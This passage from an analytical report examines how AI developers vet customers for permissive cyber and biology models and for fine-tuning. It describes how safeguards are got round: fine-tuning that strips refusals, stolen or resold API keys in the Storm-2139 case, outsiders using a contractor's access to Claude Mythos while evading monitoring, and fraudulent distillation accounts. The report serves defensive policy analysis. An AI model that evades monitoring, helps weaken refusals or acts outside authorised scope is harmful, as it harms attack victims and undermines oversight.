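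The customer must also notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or violation of the terms. This only helps if the customer notices the problem. A laboratory that keeps poor records of its staff's activity could miss an incident. It may also hesitate to report one because it could lose access.

The indemnity clause requires the customer to cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties because someone used the customer's access in violation of the terms. Government bodies are exempt if the law prevents them from agreeing to this. The cyber contract goes further by removing the usual limits on a customer's liability for the programme, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of the application. The contract also forbids sharing or reselling access and requires the customer to report unauthorised use immediately.

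An indemnity can't reverse the release of a dangerous pathogen, but it gives a company with money and a reputation a strong reason to supervise its staff. It gives a start-up with few assets less reason to do so, and does almost nothing to deter an employee who intends to cause a disaster.

The clause that lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", is probably the most useful for prevention. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, or add conditions. It does not have to prove a breach first, so it can act on a suspicion before anyone is harmed. However, this leaves an honest customer with little protection if the suspicion is mistaken. OpenAI can also change the biology terms by posting a new version, which the customer accepts by continuing to use the programme.

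### Does anyone check again?

OpenAI gets its first direct evidence of a customer's purpose from how the customer uses the model. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the company looks for activity that is "materially inconsistent" with what it approved, using automated classifiers, signs of trouble on an account, information from the customer and, where available, review by specialists. A company approved for drug discovery would stand out if it began probing other companies' networks, but a researcher who moves from a harmless protein to a dangerous one may look much like a colleague doing approved work.

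OpenAI chose not to use automated monitors that block unsafe answers from GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as the model produces them. The model still refuses clearly malicious requests, but the review of suspicious activity comes afterwards. That review can end a customer's access but cannot take back an answer the customer has already read. In April, OpenAI also warned that it may see less of a customer's activity when the customer uses the models without data retention or through another company's platform.

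The biology terms set no date for renewal. They rely on the customer to report changes and on OpenAI to ask for more information when it sees a reason to. Under the June 2025 proposal, access could instead lapse unless the customer passed a regular re-check, or end when the approved task was finished, such as finding and fixing the flaws in one piece of software. An expiry date would end access for a laboratory that had finished its project without reporting it.

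For individual Daybreak users, OpenAI repeats checks when account security changes. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to meet the security-key requirement. Anyone who later turns off the extra sign-in protection can lose access and must then verify their identity again, and approval is not guaranteed. These rules protect the account but do not cover whether the user's work has changed since OpenAI approved it.

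### Would the same checks suit fine-tuning?

None of the documented programmes offers fine-tuning. The technical specifications for OpenAI's two cyber tiers, *Daybreak Red* and *Daybreak Blue*, list fine-tuning as "Not supported". The biology terms cover research use and do not mention training.

OpenAI once required an identity check for fine-tuning. In 2025, it opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to "verified organizations", according to its *Fine-tuning updates*. According to a user's account, *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, someone in the organisation uploaded photographs of their ID and face, and OpenAI accepted them immediately. This check would deter someone who wanted to stay anonymous, but an instant decision based on two photographs seems unlikely to have assessed what the customer wanted to teach the model.

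A fuller check could reuse most of the biology form, but it would also have to cover the training data and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader. The data and grader are better evidence of a customer's purpose than a paragraph on a form. However, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can still weaken a model's refusals.

The provider would also need to know who will use the finished model. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from building their access into products for outsiders, so everyone who uses the less restricted model should belong to the approved organisation. Applying the same rule to fine-tuning would exclude the many companies that fine-tune a model to build it into a product. Without the rule, people the provider had never checked could use the model through an approved company's product.

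## Is it safer when the developer does the training?

A developer can also do the training itself. In a custom-model partnership, it trains a model for one customer on that customer's data. A developer-tuned variant is a specialised or more permissive model that the developer plans and trains, usually for a profession such as security testing or drug research, and then offers to approved customers. OpenAI has tried both. They give it far more control over what a model learns than its self-serve service did, but they add less control over what customers do with the finished model. The variants for security work also pose a further risk, because OpenAI has trained them to help with attacks that its public models refuse to assist.

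### Custom models for single customers

OpenAI announced its Custom Models programme in November 2023. By April 2024 it had met dozens of customers to discuss their needs and was offering two levels of service, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024).

The lighter one, assisted fine-tuning, starts from an existing model. OpenAI's engineers use settings and training methods that the self-serve service did not offer, and they help the customer prepare the data and build tests to measure the result. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company with over 30 million subscribers, wanted GPT-4 to handle customer-service conversations in Korean. After several weeks of joint work, OpenAI reported that the quality of the model's conversation summaries had risen by 35% and its accuracy in recognising what callers wanted by 33%.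 Satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5.

A custom-trained model takes much more work. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, had already tried prompting, document search and ordinary fine-tuning, but the models still lacked enough knowledge of case law. OpenAI added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal material at an intermediate stage of training. It then used feedback from attorneys to adapt the later stages, which shape how a model answers. The attorneys preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. OpenAI also reported an 83% increase in factual responses but gave no starting rate, so the improvement is hard to judge.

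OpenAI's application page offers the programme to "selected organizations" with "billions of tokens at minimum" of their own data, and promises each one exclusive access to its own model. Neither that page nor the 2024 announcement gives a price. At OpenAI's later self-serve rate for GPT-4o, $25 per million tokens, a single pass over Harvey's 10 billion tokens would cost $250,000, excluding staff costs.

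It is unclear whether OpenAI still takes on this work in late 2026. The application page still describes custom versions of GPT-4, a 2023 model, so OpenAI seems not to have revised it for some time. In May 2026 the company added a notice about the end of self-serve fine-tuning to its 2024 announcement, but the notice doesn't mention custom models. Three days later, it launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). The new company's engineers work inside customers' organisations and connect OpenAI's models to their data, tools and internal controls. It looks like the commercial successor to the custom work, but the launch announcement doesn't mention training models for customers, and the engineers customise the software around a model rather than the model's weights.

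### Variants for a whole profession

OpenAI has released four models for security work in 2026. It made the first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, by fine-tuning GPT-5.4 to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without seeing the source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the second, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable. In its example, a user asks to run a command on a live server by exploiting a known flaw. GPT-5.5, even with the filters relaxed for an approved defender, offers a harmless way to check whether the server is exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and tests it on a practice server.

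Later versions were more skilled as well as more permissive. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, and OpenAI says in its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement that it also trained this model to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

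| Model | First release | What OpenAI changed | First customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 2026 | Fewer refusals; analysis of compiled software | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 2026 | Mainly fewer refusals | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 2026 | Even fewer refusals; more skill with flaws and exploits | Daybreak Red customers |
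| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | More skill again; training to stay within authorised limits | A select group of Daybreak Red customers |

OpenAI measured how the training affected refusals with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model behind GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards. When OpenAI removed the outside filters, as it does for Daybreak Blue customers, the figure rose only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%, so nearly all of the change came from training. OpenAI deliberately reduced refusals through training, as Qi and colleagues did to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, but it kept some safeguards in place.

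By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents the model as having deeper knowledge of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics, and more skill in using scientific databases. OpenAI first gave access to qualified US companies in April, and early customers included Amgen and Moderna. In September it opened access to eligible organisations worldwide.

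The measured gains over OpenAI's general models are modest. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, an updated version of GPT‑Rosalind scored 27.5% on a test of medicinal chemistry, compared with 25.1% for GPT-5.5. On a test of help with laboratory procedures, it scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI now gives customers one of two levels of access, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery level is for everyday work such as reading literature and planning experiments. The Research level is for work at the frontier of biology, and a limited set of Research customers can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly, even though some Research customers can use the stronger model. It evidently relies on its additional review of Research applicants to replace some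 of the monitoring.

### What the developer gains

A developer-tuned variant isn't trained on the customer's data, which is probably its biggest safety advantage over self-serve tuning. The customer can't hide harmful examples in the training data or accidentally weaken the model's refusals with harmless ones. Customers can still give GPT-Rosalind their own data to use during a task, but this doesn't change its weights. The drawback is that a drug company can't get a model trained on its private laboratory results this way.

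In a custom-model partnership, the customer supplies data, but the developer's staff learn a lot about where it came from and what it is for. Staff who spend weeks working with a phone company's engineers would probably notice if the data had little to do with phones. By contrast, a reviewer of an online application sees only a written description of the project.

The developer also chooses how to train. It could routinely mix safety examples into the data, as Qi and colleagues did, or follow training on the customer's material with training to refuse harmful requests. Customers who run their own training have less reason to take these steps and may not know they are needed. OpenAI's account of the SK Telecom and Harvey projects mentions neither step.

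Testing before delivery can catch failures in training. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives an example from a general model. SecureBio's researchers received several versions of the model on 26 October, including an early one with the external biology filters switched off. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have blocked these requests at launch, but the model's own refusals provided little backup until OpenAI updated it.

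SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after receiving access. Nobody could give that much attention to every model that customers train through a self-serve service, where OpenAI relied on automated tests. A specialist who can probe one model for days is more likely to find an unexpected weakness.

A developer that does the training can also turn a customer down before training begins. OpenAI tells applicants to Daybreak that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access. The developer can also withdraw a finished model, as any provider of hosted models can. OpenAI, for instance, will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API, the interface that customers' software uses, on 1 February 2027.

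### Ten billion tokens and other difficulties

The advantage of seeing the data shrinks as the data grows. Ten billion tokens are roughly 7.5 billion English words, which would take one person about 250 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. Staff on a project of Harvey's size can therefore read only samples and must leave the rest to software.

Reading a random sample is a poor way to find rare harmful examples. If a customer hides 100 of them among a million ordinary ones, staff who read 1,000 examples at random have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one. Software can scan the whole set, but court judgments describe crimes in detail, so a filter would have the same trouble with them as with forum moderation data. In such a large set, 100 harmful examples would probably do much less damage than they did in the 2023 experiments, where they were the only training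 data. But a customer could hide more, and the developer would still have to detect them.

Commercial pressure is a second difficulty. A self-serve provider loses almost nothing by rejecting a training job worth a few dollars, but a developer whose researchers have spent weeks with one large client loses much more by stopping. The people who know the project best may also be reluctant to recommend stopping. Variants are also becoming a business of their own. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its sales to companies and has hired a chief revenue officer from the security-software industry.

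OpenAI's record in August 2026 is mixed. It postponed its general model Astra after tests found that the model had critical hacking abilities, which suggests that safety findings can delay a major product. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-5.6-Cyber to defenders a few days later. OpenAI had tested that model and found it less dangerous than Astra, but released it before publishing the full safety report.

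Training a model also gives the developer little control over how the customer uses it. SK Telecom wanted its model for customer service, and Harvey makes software for attorneys. In products like these, the customer normally writes the standing instructions, connects the model to other software and decides who can use it. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by limiting its variants to internal use, but approved customers still make important choices. In August, OpenAI advised users of its cyber models to run them in isolated systems, away from the open internet. It was also "strongly encouraging" customers to switch on a feature that checks an AI agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out, but customers could ignore both recommendations.

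The most serious objection to training by the developer concerns the cyber variants. A criminal who takes over an account with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber gets a model that OpenAI has already trained to comply and to write better exploits. Taking over a self-serve account in 2024 gave access only to a weaker, ordinary model, whose refusals the criminal still had to remove. If someone stole the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI could no longer monitor the model or switch it off.

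OpenAI rates the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Cyber as Critical on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Shao reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Nobody had previously known about 588 of those flaws. The exploits could let someone with ordinary access to a machine take complete control of it.

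OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means the model does something its user did not intend, such as attacking a system outside the agreed test. Better customer checks would not prevent that, which is one reason to train a model to respect the limits of a task. In April, OpenAI wrote that permissive models need more restrictive deployment. It has started each release with a small group and then tended to widen access. When it launched GPT-6 Cyber, for example, it planned to include all Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

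### How the arrangements compare

| | Self-serve tuning | Custom-model partnership | Developer-tuned variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer sees | The uploaded data, but little of the project | The data and the project, though it can read only samples of a large data set | All of the training, since the customer supplies none of it |
| Scale | Thousands of customers and hundreds of thousands of models | Dozens of customers in discussions by April 2024 | One model shared by many approved customers |
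| Cost to the customer | Less than 20 cents for a very small job | No published price; weeks of expert work | No training bill; published usage rates for GPT-Rosalind |
| If one customer proves bad | The developer shuts down that customer's model | The developer shuts down that customer's model and loses a large contract | The developer closes the account, and other customers keep the model |

A security company could pass every check and then start breaking into other firms. If it had trained its own model through a self-serve service, the provider could switch that model off without affecting anyone else. A custom model would be just as easy to isolate, but OpenAI's researchers would have helped make it good at the job. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI would close the company's account and leave the model running for everyone else.

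If a shared variant turns out to help with something it should refuse, every approved customer has the same fault, and withdrawing the model interrupts all their work. But the developer has only one model to repair. In a self-serve service, the same kind of fault could be spread across thousands of separately trained models, most of which nobody at the provider has examined.

For a company that wants a model trained on its own data, a partnership with the developer is probably safer than self-serve tuning of the same base model, mainly because there are few such projects and experts work on each. A variant that mostly adds knowledge, as GPT-Rosalind does, is probably safer still. The case for the cyber variants is weaker. They make sense if defenders gain more from them than attackers would gain from occasional stolen or misused access, and that depends on how well OpenAI chooses and monitors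 its customers.

### What OpenAI has published about safety review

OpenAI has published much less about the safety of its custom models than about its variants. The results for SK Telecom and Harvey in its 2024 announcement all measure usefulness. OpenAI does not say whether it tested the finished models for weakened refusals, how it screened the customers' data, or whether it turned down any project as too risky. It may have done all of this, but the omission still matters because Qi and colleagues had published their findings on ordinary data six months earlier.

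OpenAI publishes system cards for the variants, reporting each model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers hacking ability, the conditions of access, and tests of virology troubleshooting and of predicting whether coronaviruses can enter cells. GPT-6 Cyber also came with a card. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it published only the model's overall rating and a few test results, and promised the card for "a later date".

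A system card helps outsiders judge how dangerous a model could be, but they also need to know how well the company selects its customers. OpenAI's guides to Daybreak and GPT-Rosalind explain at length how to apply and set up an account, but they do not state how many applicants OpenAI has rejected or how many approved customers it has removed.

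## Does vetting stop misuse by customers who pass it?

Without figures on rejected applicants and removed customers, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how often its checks fail. The best public evidence comes from incidents at Anthropic and Microsoft, where most of the intruders bypassed the checks by using a contractor's access, stealing a genuine customer's credentials, or buying access from a reseller. Vetting applicants does little to stop any of these methods. It works better against people who would have to apply in their own name and are reluctant to do so.

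### Seven routes to misuse

A vetted system can end up serving a bad purpose in at least seven ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Route | Example | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | A banned customer applies with a stranger's passport | Comparing a live photograph with the ID |
| Front organisation | A registered "research company" exists only to obtain access | Looking for real staff, owners and past work |
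| Dishonest employee | A chemist at a real drug company has a private purpose | Supervision by the employer; review of use |
| Stolen credentials | A thief finds a customer's access key in published code | Limiting access to approved devices and network addresses |
| Resale | An approved start-up passes strangers' requests to the model | Looking for unusual volume and for linked accounts |
| Changed purpose | A struggling security firm turns to extortion | Renewing approval; comparing use with the application |
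| Harm without intent | A school app's tuned model has lost its refusals | Testing the tuned model before release |

Only false identities and front organisations are mainly problems of application screening, and front organisations are harder to detect. A month-old company with one director and no website looks suspicious, but many honest start-ups look the same. A patient criminal can also buy a small firm that already has a history.

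A dishonest employee passes every identity check using true information. A customer whose purpose changes after approval is even harder to detect through vetting, since there may have been nothing to find at the time. In both cases, detection depends on what the provider notices after approval, when it can compare the customer's actual requests with the application.

Someone who steals a vetted customer's credentials can misuse the model even if the vetting was done perfectly. A physical security key protects a person's sign-in, but a company's software usually connects with an API key, a secret code stored in the program that works without anyone present. Anyone who copies the code can send requests as the customer. Restricting the key to the customer's own network addresses helps, which is presumably why OpenAI does this by default for GPT-6 Cyber. Theft matters more for fine-tuning than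 for ordinary access, because the account may already contain a tuned model with weakened refusals, which the thief could use without training anything.

A reseller may have given its true name and a plausible purpose, but the provider still knows nothing about the people sending the requests.

No check of identity or intent can catch harm that nobody intended, so the provider has to test the tuned model itself.

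### What a fairly good check would achieve

Malicious applicants are probably few compared with honest ones, which limits what even a good check can do. In an invented example, 10,000 honest and 10 malicious applicants ask for access, and the provider's check stops 80% of the malicious ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. The check would reject 500 honest applicants and stop 8 malicious ones, and the other 2 malicious applicants would get access.

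| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10,000 | 10 |
| Approved | 9,500 | 2 |
| Rejected | 500 | 8 |

The check reduces the malicious share from about one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 4,750 approved customers. But 500 of the 508 rejected applicants, or 98%, are honest, so a rejection is very weak evidence against anyone. If providers shared lists of everyone they had rejected, as opposed to customers they had caught misusing a model, almost everyone on them would be innocent.

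If vetting stops 80% of malicious applicants, two out of ten will pass on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm they could do. For spam or petty fraud, cutting ten offenders to two is a large improvement. For help with a biological weapon, even one may be too many, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Vetting would have to stop about 99% of malicious applicants to bring that chance below 10%.

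Vetting stops fewer malicious applicants if they can reapply after being rejected. If each attempt has the same independent 80% chance of failing, the chance of passing at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20% after one attempt, 36% after two, 67% after five and 89% after ten. If all ten malicious applicants tried five times, six or seven would probably get in.

But forbidding second attempts would hurt honest applicants. If each application has a 5% chance of wrongful rejection, a second attempt would get all but about 25 of the 500 honest applicants rejected the first time approved. A provider has to allow appeals without letting the same person return under another name, so it needs to recognise repeat applicants. OpenAI's rule that one person can verify only one account or organisation helps with this.

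The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that each attempt has an independent chance of success. Suppose eight of ten malicious applicants use forged documents, which the check always catches, and the other two are employees of real companies, whom it never catches. The check still stops 80%, but retrying doesn't change the result because the forgers always fail and the insiders pass the first time. A better document check wouldn't change it either. Applicants may also learn from each rejection, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. A single success rate for vetting is therefore not very informative unless the provider also says which kinds of applicant the vetting catches.

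### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. In testing, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a chosen group access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group consisted of 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations.

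A few outsiders were using the model the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. The outsiders belonged to a private Discord channel whose members gather information about unreleased AI models. The outsiders gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

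To reach Claude Mythos, the unauthorized users needed permission and the model's web address. The permission came from a member of the channel who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They guessed the address from the regular pattern Anthropic used for its models' addresses. Some of their knowledge of that pattern came from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers had reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool.

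Press accounts differ on what the contractor's employee did. SiliconANGLE says the group used the employee's credentials, while Tom's Hardware describes a worker who got into the model and then gave others access. The Next Web says only that the employee seems to have been partly involved. The insider was probably dishonest, but public reports don't establish how willingly they took part.

The group reportedly avoided security work and asked Mythos for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Filters for dangerous requests would have had nothing to flag. Anthropic might have caught the group by checking where the requests came from or asking why a contractor's account was building websites. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

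Anthropic said it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. AIChief's *China suspected of Mythos breach*, a much weaker source, says the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered it. That fits the 14 days between the announcement and Bloomberg's article, and would mean that Anthropic found out at about the same time as the public. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

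The outsiders never applied for access, and the contractor whose access they used was a supplier, so a check on customers would not have covered it. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners badly. A developer that restricts a model to 50 organisations also has to account for the evaluators, cloud staff and everyone else who can reach it.

The number of people with access matters as well as the number of organisations. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". A rough calculation with invented numbers supports him. If 2,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already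 have had the model, but gave no evidence.

### Storm-2139 and stolen Azure keys

Microsoft has documented the clearest case of criminals using genuine customers' accounts. In December 2024, its Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. In the amended complaint of February 2025, Microsoft (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen customer credentials and custom software to break into the computers running its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sold OpenAI's models.

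Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members of a network the company calls Storm-2139 divided the work. "Creators" wrote tools for abusing the AI service, and "providers" adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. The network collected customers' publicly exposed credentials, altered what the service would do, and then resold access to it. Buyers also got detailed instructions for producing forbidden material, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

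Better vetting of Azure customers would probably not have helped, because the account holders were real customers whose keys had been stolen. Their identity records would have led an investigator to the wrong people. Stricter handling of keys could have helped, either if customers had not exposed them or if Microsoft had added safeguards such as refusing requests from unfamiliar networks.

The Storm-2139 case shows that a market exists for AI services with altered safeguards, although its users got theirs without fine-tuning a model. A fine-tuned model that no longer refuses requests would be an obvious product to sell in that market.

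### Accounts by the thousand

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own findings about competitors, although it says it identified each company with high confidence.

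Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. These services ran large networks of fraudulent accounts and spread the traffic across Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

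The retry calculation applies almost directly here. If a check stops 99% of false applications, a network that makes 500 independent attempts is nearly certain to get at least one account and will average about five. Spreading use across many accounts also makes each one inconspicuous. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, matching timing and repeated prompts, none of which a reviewer reading one application at a time could have seen.

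Anthropic also found that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. An applicant's status matters in all three, and it is fairly easy to imitate. A trusted-access programme for researchers can be exploited in a similar way unless its checks are much stronger.

Anthropic tightened verification on all three routes. Even so, it later accused operators linked to Alibaba of a bigger campaign involving almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges, or about 640,000 a day. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* dates the campaign to between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The tighter checks did not stop the campaign, but they may have made it more expensive or forced it onto other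 routes. Anthropic has not published figures that would show whether they did either.

OpenAI reported a similar problem in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Most of this evidence concerns light checks on ordinary accounts. Getting 25,000 accounts through a review like the one for Daybreak Red would be far harder, since each would need a convincing company and a person with genuine documents. Stronger checks therefore do much more against operations that need many accounts than against those that need only one, such as removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning.

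### Resold access in real attacks

On 24 November 2026, officials of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. The attackers were using software written to test companies' defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The effects ranged from outages to attackers taking over victims' systems.

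This is good evidence that illegally resold access has reached people who use it for real attacks. But the officials did not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models, which companies' models the resellers offered, or whether the resellers had stolen their accounts, faked them or passed a check to get them.

Attackers can also avoid vetting by using open models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that older models such as China's DeepSeek, which anyone can download, worked well enough for many attackers and had safeguards that were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, and the system found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Even perfect vetting of every closed model's customers would not have prevented that attack.

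The NCSC officials added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. Attackers who rely on old, unrepaired flaws don't need the best model. Vetting would matter more for attacks that only the best models make possible, such as those that use previously unknown flaws.

### Malicious fine-tuning

None of these incidents involved a customer who trained a hosted model for a harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covers seven areas of harm: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and illicit distillation. Malicious fine-tuning is not among them. The best-documented cases of people removing a hosted model's refusals are still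 those by researchers such as Qi and colleagues, who did it to show that it was possible.

That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that vetting has prevented such cases. OpenAI's service was open to almost anyone for most of its existence, so if attackers made little use of it, strict checks can't be the reason. They may have found it easier to use a clever prompt or an open model. Some may also have fine-tuned a model without anyone noticing, or a provider may have noticed and didn't disclose it. Anthropic's report is weak evidence because customers can fine-tune only one version of Claude, a small model from 2024, and because the company chose its most notable cases instead of listing all of them.

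The same report offers slightly better evidence that restricting access helps. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse it describes involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Attackers may have wanted these models and failed to get them. But the models were newer and had been available for only part of the period. Some misuse could also have been missed, since the Discord group shows that unauthorised use could go on for days without any noticeable sign of harm.

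### Does vetting deter anyone?

Supporters of vetting can accept all of this and still defend it, because vetting can be useful without stopping everyone. It is enough if it makes misuse harder, discourages people who are only mildly motivated, and gives investigators a name to start from. Each of these claims holds for only some kinds of attacker.

The most plausible benefit of vetting is that it discourages casual misuse. A request for a passport and a selfie would put off many people acting out of curiosity or spite, particularly if they feared that a prosecutor might see the record later. Nobody has published a measurement of how many people would be put off, or how many would turn to an open model instead.

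How much the cost of passing vetting deters attackers depends on how many people share it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each false application costs $2,000 in documents and company fees and has a 20% chance of success. An attacker would then need five attempts and spend $10,000 on average. That would stop most individuals, but it would be a minor expense for a company that wants millions of answers to train a competing model, and a reseller with 1,000 buyers could recover it by charging each of them $10. Resale is therefore the biggest threat to this part of the argument, and finding resellers and closing their accounts quickly does more to keep the cost to each attacker high than adding another question to the application form.

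Companies have been more successful at investigating misuse, though not always because of identity checks. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It relied on network addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies. Microsoft identified four members of Storm-2139, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, within about two months of its first filing, and said it had also identified two in the United States. The filing helped Microsoft gather information, and none of the four had registered as customers under their real names.

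A verified identity is most useful when the account holder is responsible for the misuse, as with a dishonest employee, a reseller or a customer who changes purpose, because investigators can question the right person at once. If the credentials were stolen, investigators can still use the record to identify the victim, who can help find out when and how the theft happened.

Microsoft also claims that its lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. A court order let it seize a website that the network depended on, and after the filings became public, members speculated about who the defendants were and began to blame one another. Several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. These reactions suggest that members valued their anonymity and were distressed to lose it. But other members published the lawyers' names, photographs and personal details, which suggests that they were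 not thoroughly frightened. Microsoft did not report whether theft of Azure credentials fell afterwards.

Deterrence would also be hard to see in a provider's own statistics. If half of the ten malicious applicants in the earlier example did not apply because of the check, the provider would reject four instead of eight and approve one instead of two. It would appear to be catching fewer bad customers even though its vetting had become more effective. To measure the benefit, it would have to compare misuse before and after introducing the checks, or between services with stronger and weaker checks. No frontier developer is known to have published such a comparison.

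## What still needs checking after a customer is approved?

A provider that approves a customer still knows little about what that customer will train. An approved company can accidentally weaken its model's refusals, an employee can use its access for private purposes, or a thief can steal its credentials. Providers therefore also screen the training data, test the tuned model before release, filter requests and answers during use, and monitor for misuse afterwards. These checks also make mistakes. Customers report that providers refused ordinary files, and a research tool that audits whole training jobs missed almost half of the malicious jobs in its main test.

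### From upload to everyday use

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives an unusually clear account of the checks before release. The early 2025 version applied to GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Microsoft said one aim was to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes.

Before training starts, Microsoft's software scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails. The customer gets a message listing the categories involved, with a request to fix the data and try again. Microsoft does not state the severity level in its description of the check. Its ordinary content filters use a four-step scale from safe to high, and Microsoft says they automatically block high-severity content and often block medium-severity content.

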